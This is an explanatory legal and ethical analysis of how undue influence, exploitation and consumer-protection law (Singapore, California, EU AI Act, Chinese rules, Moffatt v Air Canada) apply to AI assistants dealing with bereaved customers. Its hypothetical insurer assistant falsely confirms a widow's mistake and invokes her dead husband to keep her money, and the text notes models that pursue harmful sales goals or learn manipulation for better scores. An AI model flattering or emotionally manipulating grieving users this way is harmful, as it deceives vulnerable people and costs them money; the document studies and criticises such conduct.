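The Singapore Court of Appeal's *BOM v BOK and another appeal* (2018) concerned a wealthy man of 29 whose mother had been killed in March 2014. Police had cordoned off her house, where he had mostly lived, so he was staying with his wife's family. Three days after the funeral, he and his sister read their mother's will, which covered assets of about 54 million Singapore dollars. That afternoon his wife, a former lawyer, handwrote a deed placing everything he owned in trust for their infant son, with the couple as trustees. He refused to sign, they argued, and he signed that evening.

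The trial judge found that the wife had falsely told her husband that the deed would take effect only when he died. Her father, a senior lawyer, made the request seem legitimate and did not correct her. She also threatened to make her husband leave the house. Because he owned other properties, the Court of Appeal thought this threat had less to do with homelessness than with his loneliness. She knew that she and their son were the only family he felt he had left.

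The court set the deed aside for actual undue influence, which required him to prove four things: that his wife could influence him, that she did, that her influence was undue, and that it brought about the deed. The court also relied on misrepresentation, mistake and unconscionability. In Singapore, unconscionability means exploiting a serious weakness, which can be emotional. The weakness must acutely affect the person's ability to protect their interests, and the other party must have known or had reason to know of it. The other party then has to show that the transaction was fair, just and reasonable. The court thought unconscionability might be virtually identical to actual undue influence.

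His wife's side argued that he was lucid, and expert witnesses for both sides agreed that he had the mental capacity to sign. The court replied that undue influence does not require incapacity. This fits the psychological evidence, which suggests that most bereaved people can make decisions. A court can protect a grieving person from pressure without treating grief as incompetence.

Her side also pointed out that he had been suspicious enough to lie to her about the will at lunch that day. But his own expert witness had testified that suspicion does not make influence impossible, particularly in bereavement. An insurer would therefore have a weak defence if it argued only that the widow must have been on her guard because she knew it was a business.

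The Court of Appeal rejected the trial judge's additional finding of presumed influence. The judge had reasoned that the wife was in effect acting as her husband's lawyer, because he usually relied on her for legal advice. The court held that sharing legal knowledge with a spouse does not normally create a professional relationship. By analogy, an assistant that explains how an account works does not automatically become the customer's financial adviser.

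The man in the case gave away everything he owned, without independent advice, after a false statement, a threat and pressure from two lawyers. His circumstances were far more extreme than those of a customer who has only received a sympathetic message, and the case does not establish a general rule that people can undo whatever they sign while grieving.

### Signs of excessive persuasion

American courts have tried to define more precisely when persuasion becomes undue influence. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California Court of Appeal case, the teacher Donald Odorizzi had resigned a day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity that a court later dismissed. According to Odorizzi, he had not slept for 40 hours when the school superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. He said they assured him they had his best interests at heart, and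 told him that there was no time to consult a lawyer and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once.

The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It listed seven common signs:

- discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing the business at once
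- putting extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of outside advisers on that person's side
- telling the person there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers

If several of these elements are present, a court may call the persuasion excessive. If the school officials had taken unfair advantage of Odorizzi's distress, he did not need to show that they had lied or that he had a relationship of trust with them. The court allowed him to pursue his claim but did not decide whether his account was true.

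As one example, the court cited an older case, *Moore v. Moore*, in which a pregnant woman's husband had been shot dead. A day or two after the funeral, four members of his family persuaded her to sign over her whole interest in his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. The transfer could have waited for weeks without harming anyone, and nobody had offered another explanation for the timing, so the judges inferred that the family had chosen the moment because she was in shock.

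Some of the seven signs mean less when the persuader is an assistant on a phone. In another of the court's examples, a property broker and four other people went to a woman's house at one in the morning to get her signature. If a widow writes to her insurer's assistant at that hour, she has chosen both the time and the place, so neither suggests pressure. Urgency and discouragement from taking advice are as strong a sign of pressure from an assistant as from a person.

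The court protected ordinary selling. Someone who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman used all her wiles. The court also said the school district could have acted properly if the superintendent had called Odorizzi to the office a day or two later, explained his options, told him he could consult anyone he wished, and let him decide overnight. An insurer could adapt this procedure for its assistant with few changes.

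### California's four-part definition

California adopted a more detailed definition in 2013, which took effect the following year. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity". Courts must consider four matters:

- **The victim's vulnerability.** Examples include illness, isolation and emotional distress. It also matters whether the influencer knew, or should have known, about the vulnerability.
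- **The influencer's apparent authority.** Examples include being a family member, a care provider, a legal professional or an expert.
- **The tactics.** These include controlling access to information, using affection or intimidation, and making changes in haste or at inappropriate times.
- **The fairness of the result.** Courts can look at the economic consequences for the victim, at any departure from what the victim had previously intended, and at what the victim received in return.

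An unfair result alone is not enough to establish undue influence. But a judge can find undue influence without all four elements, according to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019), a training course for people who investigate elder abuse.

Because the definition lists affection among the tactics, kindness can count as evidence of undue influence, which matters for emotionally tuned assistants. Kindness alone is not enough, since the definition also requires excessive persuasion and an unfair result.

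The definition belongs to a law against the abuse of elders (people aged 65 or over) and dependent adults. That law covers companies as well as individuals, since it applies to "a person or entity", as quoted in a life insurance opinion published by Cetient. It covers keeping someone's property through undue influence as well as taking it, and victims who win can recover their lawyers' fees. The California Legislature's *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) also uses the definition in the state's probate law, where it supplements older rules made by judges. A younger widow with a complaint about an insurer's account might have to rely on those older rules, including those in *Odorizzi*.

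### Whether a company can do this through an assistant

The case for applying the doctrine to an emotionally tuned assistant can be set out in four steps:

1. A relationship of trust can arise from how two parties actually deal with each other, even if neither has a formal role such as solicitor.
2. An assistant that consoles bereaved customers and offers to guide them through their affairs invites this kind of trust.
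3. The company acts through its assistant, so it is responsible for how the assistant uses that trust.
4. If the company then obtains a transaction that benefits it and that ordinary motives do not explain, a court can infer undue influence.

In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls held that the question is whether one person placed enough trust in the other, not which category their relationship belongs to. The California Court of Appeal's *Mahan v. Charles W. Chan Ins. Agency, Inc.* (2017) shows how such trust might develop in insurance. An elderly couple alleged that agents had won the husband's confidence by helping him insure their home, then turned to the couple's life insurance. The husband was showing signs of cognitive decline and his wife had Alzheimer's disease. Their existing policies cost $14,000 a year. The agents allegedly replaced one of them with a policy costing $101,500 a year, and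 earned more than $100,000 in commission. The court allowed the couple to sue but did not decide whether their allegations were true.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the product. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that courts should look at how a company markets and designs an AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. An assistant advertised as a companion through bereavement invites much more trust than one that answers questions about accounts. As with attachment, months with a bereavement app might create a relationship of trust, but two questions to an insurer's assistant rarely would.

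For the third premise, there is little reason to let a company blame its software. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that existing law on apparent authority already covers customer service chatbots. Under that doctrine, a business is responsible for someone it has allowed to appear to act on its behalf. If businesses could disown what their chatbots tell people, they could use cheap automation to avoid liability. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that in a German case and a Canadian case, companies tried to treat their chatbots as third parties. The firm found no similar US decision as of June 2026, but California passed a law in 2025 that limits this defence.

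The Singapore judgment offers another argument for the third premise. The wife's side argued that she could not have exerted undue influence because only the son benefited from the deed. The Court of Appeal disagreed and cited an English case from 1757, in which a butler induced his employer to give money to the butler's relatives. The relatives could not keep the money, even though they had not influenced anyone. So even if a court treated the assistant as separate from the insurer, the insurer might not be allowed to keep what the assistant obtained for it. However, the 1757 case concerned gifts, and an insurer that pays interest on a deposit could argue that it gave something in return.

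### Sellers, loyalty and machines

Companies can object that they are sellers and owe their customers no loyalty. Tjong Tjin Tai notes in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that contract law generally allows businesses to influence people through presentation and sales skills. Customers also know that an insurer's assistant works for an insurer. If every pleasant conversation created a duty to put the customer first, companies would have good reason to make their assistants cold.

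This objection works well for a shop, but less well for a life insurer that already owes a widow $200,000, because she is asking the company that holds her money how to get it. The doctrine also does not always require loyalty. *Etridge* extends it to the exploitation of vulnerable people, and *Odorizzi* to taking unfair advantage of someone's distress, even without a relationship of trust.

Some scholars would go further and make AI companies fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in their users' interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares users with patients, who depend on a doctor's expertise and so need the doctor to be loyal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should not make design choices that put engagement, retention or revenue ahead of users' welfare. Marks would place the duty on the company that deploys the assistant and would not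 let the company avoid it through standard terms of service. Placing the duty there seems better in the insurer example, because the insurer writes the system prompt and keeps the deposits. The duty would forbid the company to exploit emotional reliance, but only within the tasks that the assistant had taken on.

These are proposals. Balkin and Zittrain suggested more than a decade ago that digital platforms should owe their users similar duties, but courts and legislatures never adopted the idea. Marks thinks it failed because people do not entrust a platform with a defined task, as they do an adviser, and argues that AI assistants are different. The argument is more convincing for an AI sold as a financial adviser than for one that answers a claims line.

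Another objection is that judges developed undue influence for relationships between people. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts have generally applied it that way, while AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans set. This lack of sentience may matter less than it seems. *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts have never treated intent simply as a report of someone's inner state, and routinely infer it or attribute it to organisations. In any case, an inference of undue influence rests on trust and an unexplained transaction, and a customer can prove both without showing what anyone intended.

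Scale is a more serious difficulty. In 2021, Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed that courts use the doctrine of undue influence against "dark patterns", website designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. As Hila Keren explains in a review on Jotwell, they conceded that this would extend the doctrine, because courts usually expect a special relationship and websites deal with strangers. Keren supports the extension and objects to the idea that only unusually dependent people deserve protection. In *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* (2023), she calls for courts to use the doctrine against every kind of manipulation in contracts. An assistant that talks with customers about their losses has something closer to a traditional relationship with them than a cookie banner does, so covering it would require a smaller extension.

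Courts have barely tested these arguments so far. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes suits over chatbots and users' mental health, but these rely on negligence and product liability. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a contract signed because of AI manipulation is valid in England and Wales.

### The widow's replies under the four-part test

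California's test gives different results for the three warm replies in the insurer example. The table assumes the widow is over 65 and leaves the money with the insurer for a year.

| | Warm and complete | Warm, agreeing with her mistake | Warm, invoking her husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Recent bereavement, which she has disclosed | The same | The same |
| Apparent authority | Some, because the insurer holds the money and knows the rules | The same | The same, plus a claim to know what her husband wanted |
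| Tactics | None | A false statement, but no pressure | An appeal to affection and an offer to act now |
| Fairness of result | Fair, because she knows the cost | $6,000 lost without her knowledge | $6,000 lost without her knowledge |

The complete reply does not amount to undue influence. She may be vulnerable and the insurer may have authority, but it has given her both interest rates and told her there is no deadline. If she still leaves the money where it is, she is entitled to make that choice.

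The reply that confirms her mistake is harmful, but it doesn't fit the definition well. It leads her to think there is nothing to decide, so it doesn't overcome her will by excessive persuasion. A lawyer could argue that the insurer controlled her access to information, but one wrong answer is weak evidence of control when she can ask someone else. Misrepresentation, which covers false statements that lead people into transactions, is probably a better basis for a claim.

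The appeal to her husband comes closest. The assistant uses her affection for him three weeks after his death, without any evidence of his wishes, and then asks, "Shall I set the account up for you now?" But it also tells her that she can move the money whenever she likes. A single gentle suggestion is much milder than the pressure in *Moore* or the Singapore case, and a court would probably not call it excessive. The case would be stronger if the assistant repeated the appeal each time she tried to withdraw the money, or discouraged her from talking to her children first.

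She would also struggle to rely on the inference described in *Etridge*. Leaving money in an account for a while after a death does not obviously call for an explanation, because many beneficiaries do it to put off a decision. Suppose the assistant had instead persuaded her to put the whole $200,000 into a ten-year product with a heavy penalty for early withdrawal. That choice would be much harder to explain by ordinary motives, and the insurer would need better evidence that she had made it freely.

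Even a successful claim might not help her much. The usual remedy is to undo the transaction, but she can already withdraw the $200,000 herself. She has lost the interest she could have earned elsewhere, so she would need a court to order compensation as well. Undoing the ten-year product, by contrast, would return money she could not otherwise withdraw without paying the penalty.

### Influence that need not be hidden

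Undue influence overlaps with manipulation, but it does not have to be covert. The husband in the Singapore case almost certainly knew that his wife was pressing him to sign, and the deed was still invalid. Similarly, an insurer that openly wore down a grieving customer could not defend itself by arguing that she knew she was being pressured.

Courts also pay more attention to the relationship and the result than most definitions of manipulation do. Janice, whose father guilt-tripped her into cancelling her travel plans, has no transaction for a court to set aside. California's definition of undue influence requires an unfair outcome, while English law does not strictly require the transaction to have been disadvantageous, although the House of Lords observed that disputes rarely arise when it was harmless.

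This focus could make undue influence easier to prove than manipulation. If a customer can show that she trusted the company with her finances and that the resulting transaction makes little sense for her, she may not need to find out why the assistant used a particular sentence. The company, which unlike her has access to the records, would then have to give an explanation.

The doctrine of undue influence is less useful against small losses spread over many people. Courts usually examine one relationship and one transaction at a time, and a customer who lost $500 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to prove how much she trusted a chatbot. An insurer could make the same baseless appeal to thousands of widows and face very few legal claims.

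## Exploitation of misfortune in ethics and consumer law

When losses are too small for customers to sue over, a regulator can still act for thousands of them at once. Some of the rules regulators enforce forbid businesses to exploit people's misfortunes, that is, to take unfair advantage of their situation. A company can do this without the pressure or abuse of trust that undue influence involves, and even without misleading anyone.

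### Honest deals that exploit people

A seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller tells no lies, and the hiker agrees to the price and is much better off with the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) still counts this as a clear case of exploitation, because the seller takes unfair advantage of the hiker's desperation.

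Making money from someone's misfortune is not always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down a house and a contractor rebuilds it at the normal market price, the contractor profits from the crime but exploits nobody. By the same reasoning, a funeral director or a bereavement app company that charges a fair price does not exploit its grieving customers.

The hard part is to explain what makes a price unfair. One suggestion is that a fair deal splits the gains equally. Suppose the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. The gains are then:

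- hiker: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000
- seller: about $1,000

The hiker gets 99.9% of the total gain. If unequal gains were the test, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, which is absurd.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what something would cost in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or urgent need. John Locke had made a similar distinction in 1661. He argued that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that is the going rate there, but that it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100.

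Wertheimer's test needs refinement, because ignorance and need don't always make a price unfair. Universities charge students for knowledge the students lack, and someone who forgot to bring lunch may pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would. Some philosophers therefore consider how the person became vulnerable. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice that left the victim with worse options. On that view, an insurer could not exploit a widow merely by profiting from the effects of her husband's natural death. Robert Goodin holds that the source of the vulnerability does not matter. His view fits the desert case better, since $1,000 for water seems no fairer if the hiker got lost through bad luck than if a thief stole the map.

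Benjamin Ferguson adds that a deal is exploitative only if the side that benefits from the unfairness believes, or should have believed, that its gains wrong the other side. His reason is that many ordinary deals are probably somewhat unfair to one side, but often neither side can tell which, so it would be odd to blame either. An insurer that tracks interest rates as part of its business should know how its own account compares.

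### When refusing to deal would be worse

Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity. A trader drives in with generators that normally cost $600 and sells them for $1,200. A family that values a generator at $1,500 buys one and comes out $300 ahead. Another trader stays home. Most people would condemn the trader who came, although only that trader helped the family.

The principle behind this puzzle is called the non-worseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them, provided that one has a right not to deal, both sides agree and benefit, and nobody else suffers. Someone who accepts it can conclude that the trader who came did less wrong than it seems, or that the trader who stayed at home did more, because people ought to help after a disaster.

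Most philosophers who work on exploitation doubt the claim itself. The family is $300 better off than with no deal, but a fair price of $600 would have left them $900 better off, so they lose $600 relative to a fair deal. A right to stay at home does not obviously include a right to sell on any terms. For example, an employer may be free not to hire anyone, but one who does hire may not reject candidates because of their race.

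Whether the state should intervene is a separate question. If a law capped the price at $600, the trader might not make the trip, and the family would have no generator. Allen Wood warns that preventing exploitation can leave vulnerable people worse off. The case for intervention is stronger if the seller is the only one available and would still sell at a lower price, or if the customer accepts a poor deal only because they don't know about a better one, like the widow in the insurer example.

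Her insurer cannot rely much on the non-worseness claim, because it owes her $200,000 and so has no right to refuse to deal with her. If it did not offer an account, it would have to pay her the money, and she could earn 4% elsewhere. The account leaves her $2,000 better off than keeping a cheque in a drawer for a year, but that is a very low standard.

### Exploitation without manipulation, and the reverse

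A hospice tells a family at noon that a relative's body must be collected by 5pm. Only one firm can come in time. It normally charges $600 for a collection but quotes this family $3,000, says openly that the price is high because they have no alternative, and lets them decide. They accept. The firm has exploited them without hiding anything, misleading them or making them feel guilty.

Now suppose an insurer's assistant invents a deadline to get a widow to move her money from the insurer's 1% account to a competitor's 4% account. She moves it and earns an extra $6,000 over the year, while the insurer loses a deposit. The assistant manipulated her by lying, but the insurer did not exploit her, because it gained nothing from her.

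The difference matters for choosing a remedy. An auditor who checks an assistant's messages for lies and emotional pressure would approve the firm's honest $3,000 quote. To find the exploitation, the auditor would have to compare the price with what other customers pay.

### The EU rule on using a misfortune

The European Union's 2005 *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* includes a provision that comes close to describing the widow's situation. The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise make. Article 9 lists what authorities must consider when deciding whether a business has used harassment, coercion or undue influence, including the timing and persistence of the practice and any threatening language.

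Point (c) of that list concerns exploiting "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". Under the full text in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Use of harassment, coercion and undue influence* (2005), the business must know about the misfortune and use it to influence the consumer's decision about the product.

A husband's death is clearly a specific misfortune, and the insurer knows about it because it is paying out on his life. The dispute would probably be over whether his death impaired the widow's judgement. The insurer could point to research that found only small differences in bereaved people's attention and speed. Her lawyers could reply that a person can score normally on an attention test and still not feel inclined to question an appeal that invokes her dead husband. Norway has a parallel provision, quoted by Deceptive Patterns,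 a website about manipulative design. It covers a misfortune so serious that it "may" impair judgement, which would be easier for her to show.

Point (c) is only a factor in the assessment, so a business does not break the rule just by mentioning a death. The Norwegian text defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly reduces the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The insurer has some power over the widow because it holds her money. The reply that invokes her husband's wishes also leaves out both interest rates, which makes an informed decision harder. But as with undue influence in contract law, one gentle suggestion is probably not enough pressure.

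The reply that confirms her mistake fits the ban on misleading practices better, because it contains a false statement about her rights. A regulator would have to prove only that the practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that the statement changed hers. EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. The court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way, so an insurer cannot defend a reply just by showing that every sentence is true.

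### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds two bans that apply to both the developers of AI systems and the companies that deploy them. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Evans and Nance in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

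The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to decide differently.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

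The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation.

The Commission's guidelines, which cite work by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation by AI, do not require a human being to have intended the manipulation. A system can still break the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earned it better scores. An insurer therefore could not escape the ban by letting software choose whichever sentence kept the most deposits. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

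If an assistant produces false information only incidentally, the Commission may not regard this as a deceptive technique, particularly if the developer has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. This leniency does not extend to systems meant for sensitive settings where mistakes could do serious harm. The Commission gives health, education and elections as examples, but not life insurance. A regulator could reasonably argue that a claims assistant for bereaved people is also such a system.

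The largest obstacle to applying the ban in the insurer example is showing that the harm is significant. Financial loss counts as harm, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. The widow loses $6,000 over one year, which is 3% of the payout, or nearly $26,000 over four years, about 13%. She can stop the loss at any time by moving the money, but she cannot recover the interest she has already missed. A regulator might well consider the four-year loss significant but be less sure about the one-year loss.

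The number of people affected also matters, but each person must suffer significant harm. If 100,000 widows lost $500 each, the total would be $50 million, yet the ban might not apply. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, so it is better suited to small losses spread over many customers.

Ordinary warmth is still allowed. The Commission accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is transparent, gives people accurate and relevant information, and leaves them free to choose. It also accepts that a company may openly use emotion recognition, software that infers how people feel, to improve customer support. But it considers it manipulation if a company secretly reads people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

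### Whether grief counts as a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material effect on behaviour and significant harm. Unlike the ban on manipulation, it does not require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

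Grief almost certainly doesn't qualify by itself. The Commission excludes situations "such as grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them, and that reason applies equally to grief. The drafters may even have meant "grief" when they wrote "grievances", since complaints are an odd thing to list with loneliness. Grief is usually temporary, but that alone wouldn't exclude it, because the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can qualify.

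A bereaved customer may still be covered for another reason. A widow left deep in debt by her husband's death could be in a specific economic situation, and an older widow could qualify because of her age. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with insurance offers. However, the system would have to exploit a weakness that comes from age, and an appeal to her husband's memory would probably work as well on a widow of 35.

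Prolonged grief disorder might count as a disability, since the term includes long-term mental impairments that hinder people from taking a full part in society. A court would have to decide that, and the argument would not help someone bereaved three weeks ago.

The Commission says that exploiting loneliness and similar states can still fall under the ban on manipulation, but a regulator would then have to prove that the assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique. If an assistant openly offered a grieving customer a terrible deal, neither ban would clearly apply.

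This gap follows from the Commission's definition of exploitation as making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the vulnerable person or others. Philosophers are most interested in exploitation that leaves the victim better off than before. Whether EU law could cover such deals depends on whether authorities judge harm by comparison with no deal or with a fair one. The Commission's examples suggest a comparison with a fair deal in at least some cases. For instance, it suggests that charging poorer people more for the same insurance cover could be prohibited, although they might still prefer expensive insurance to none.

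### China's rules on emotional AI

China has a more direct ban. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to AI services that imitate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional care.

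Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Providers also may not cater to users excessively, which is close to sycophancy, or foster emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. Users do not have to belong to a vulnerable group to be protected, so the rules also cover a grieving adult.

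But the rules expressly exclude customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction. An insurer's assistant that answers two questions about an account would not be covered, even if one answer invoked the customer's dead husband. A bereavement app that talks with a family for months would more likely be covered, as would a simulation of a dead grandmother that advertises meals.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. An insurer that made a $6,000 profit from each of three widows would make more than the lower maximum fine. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much more serious threat to a large company.

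The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, criticise the rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose taking people's mental state into account. The rules have extra protections for children and older people but, apart from emergency measures, none for people in acute distress as a group. A broader definition of vulnerability could help bereaved users, but it would also give companies a reason to infer their customers' mental states, which is sensitive information that they could misuse.

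New York and California have taken a narrower approach. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin (2026) compares their laws with a draft of the Chinese rules and concludes that the American laws mostly leave users to decide how close to become to an AI, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm.

### A false promise about bereavement fares

A customer may not need to prove exploitation or manipulation to win compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed a bereaved customer money because its chatbot had given wrong information.

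Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

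An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outward flight and later $845.38 for the return, then applied for the discount on 17 November, within the 90 days. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

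Moffatt brought the claim without a lawyer. To succeed, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them.

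Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and the outward flight at the reduced fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. With both sums corrected, the difference is $670.88.

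Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada exploited Moffatt's grief. It charged an ordinary fare, and offering bereaved travellers a discount is close to the opposite of exploiting them. Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, but did not find that it had planned the error. Its conduct is harder to defend after February 2023, when it knew its chatbot had misled a bereaved customer and still kept the money. But Moffatt did not have to show that the airline had exploited them, planned the error or knowingly kept the money, or that grief had affected their judgement.

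The same reasoning would also apply to the reply that confirms the widow's mistake, although a small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere. If she could show that she would otherwise have moved the money, her loss over a year would be $6,000. She would not need to find out whether the answer came from sycophancy, a gap in the model's knowledge or an instruction to mislead her.

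The claim would not help her challenge the reply that invokes her husband. Its statement that he wanted her to be looked after may well be true, and its suggestion that keeping the money there would honour him is hard to disprove. She would have to rely on what the reply omitted, or on the rules against aggressive and manipulative practices.

### Whether an honest reply can exploit the widow

In the warm and complete reply, the assistant discloses that comparable accounts pay more than the insurer's. If the account is such a bad deal, offering it to a grieving woman may be exploitation even when the assistant describes it kindly and honestly, since the seller in the desert was also honest about the price.

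The reply itself does not exploit the widow. Unlike the hiker, who has no other source of water, she can choose a better account, and the assistant has just told her so. She has the relevant information and the time to use it, which removes most of what would make the price unfair on Wertheimer's test. If she leaves the money where it is for a month because she cannot face more paperwork, the delay costs her about $500, but she makes that choice knowingly, and it may be a sensible one.

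The account might be exploitative. Suppose 1,000 widows receive this reply and 300 of them still leave the full sum with the insurer for a year, giving up $1.8 million in total. Some will have decided that the convenience is worth the cost, while others will have meant to move the money but never done so. If the insurer set the rate at 1% because it expected exhausted, grieving customers not to move their money, it would be profiting from their condition, and it could not claim ignorance under Ferguson's test.

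One way to check is to compare what the insurer offers people who are not bereaved. If it pays ordinary savers 4% on an equally safe and flexible product and pays beneficiaries 1%, it is treating beneficiaries much as Locke's merchant treated the captain who needed an anchor. If it pays everyone 1%, the account may just be poor value. The insurer would still benefit from customers' reluctance to move their money, but many banks do the same with people who are not grieving.

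How the money got into the account also matters. A widow who reads both rates and chooses the account has agreed to its terms, but she has agreed to nothing if the insurer opens it automatically and she never answers the message. A complete explanation does little for her if she never reads the chat. The insurer could avoid the problem by paying a competitive rate, or by sending her the money unless she asks for the account.

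The EU's bans would probably not prohibit an openly disclosed rate of 1%, because they mainly concern how a business influences people, and this reply influences her fairly. An insurer could therefore keep everything its assistant says lawful and still make too much money from bereaved people. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine the account as well as the conversation.

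## Which safeguards have evidence behind them

One way to protect a customer like the widow is to examine the account. Companies and regulators could also change what she learns about the assistant, when she has to decide, or what the insurer may tell the assistant to do. The table grades each safeguard by who took part in the tests. "Tested on others" covers simulated customers and volunteers who were not in distress. "Argued only" means the safeguard is supported only by reasoning or by evidence about something similar.

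| Safeguard | Grade | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "this is an AI" | Tested on others | Does not make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive |
| Disclosing the company's aim | Tested on others | Halved persuasion in one experiment |
| An adviser disclosing a bonus | Tested on others | Can make people more likely to follow the advice |
| Publishing prices | Tested on distressed people | No clear increase in shopping around for funerals |
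| A right to cancel | Tested on others | Customers rarely use it |
| Asking customers to confirm later | Tested on others | Promising, with little testing so far |
| Keeping sales out of supportive conversations | Argued only | Indirect support from a shopping experiment |
| Limiting what companies can instruct | Tested on others | A few models resist harmful sales goals, but most do not |
| Testing and training models for warmth and accuracy | Tested on others | Finds and reduces errors in simulated conversations |
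| Human handover and independent advice | Argued only | Depends on who the human works for |
| Comparing customers' outcomes | Argued only | Could reveal harm that satisfaction surveys miss |

The grades measure the amount of testing, not success. The only safeguard with the top grade is also one of the more disappointing.

### Saying "this is an AI"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice a few days earlier. Each of their 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it and was instructed to hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner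 during it identified the content as AI-generated.

Almost all participants who saw the notice (98%) remembered it, but it probably gave them no new information. Even in the group without a notice, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

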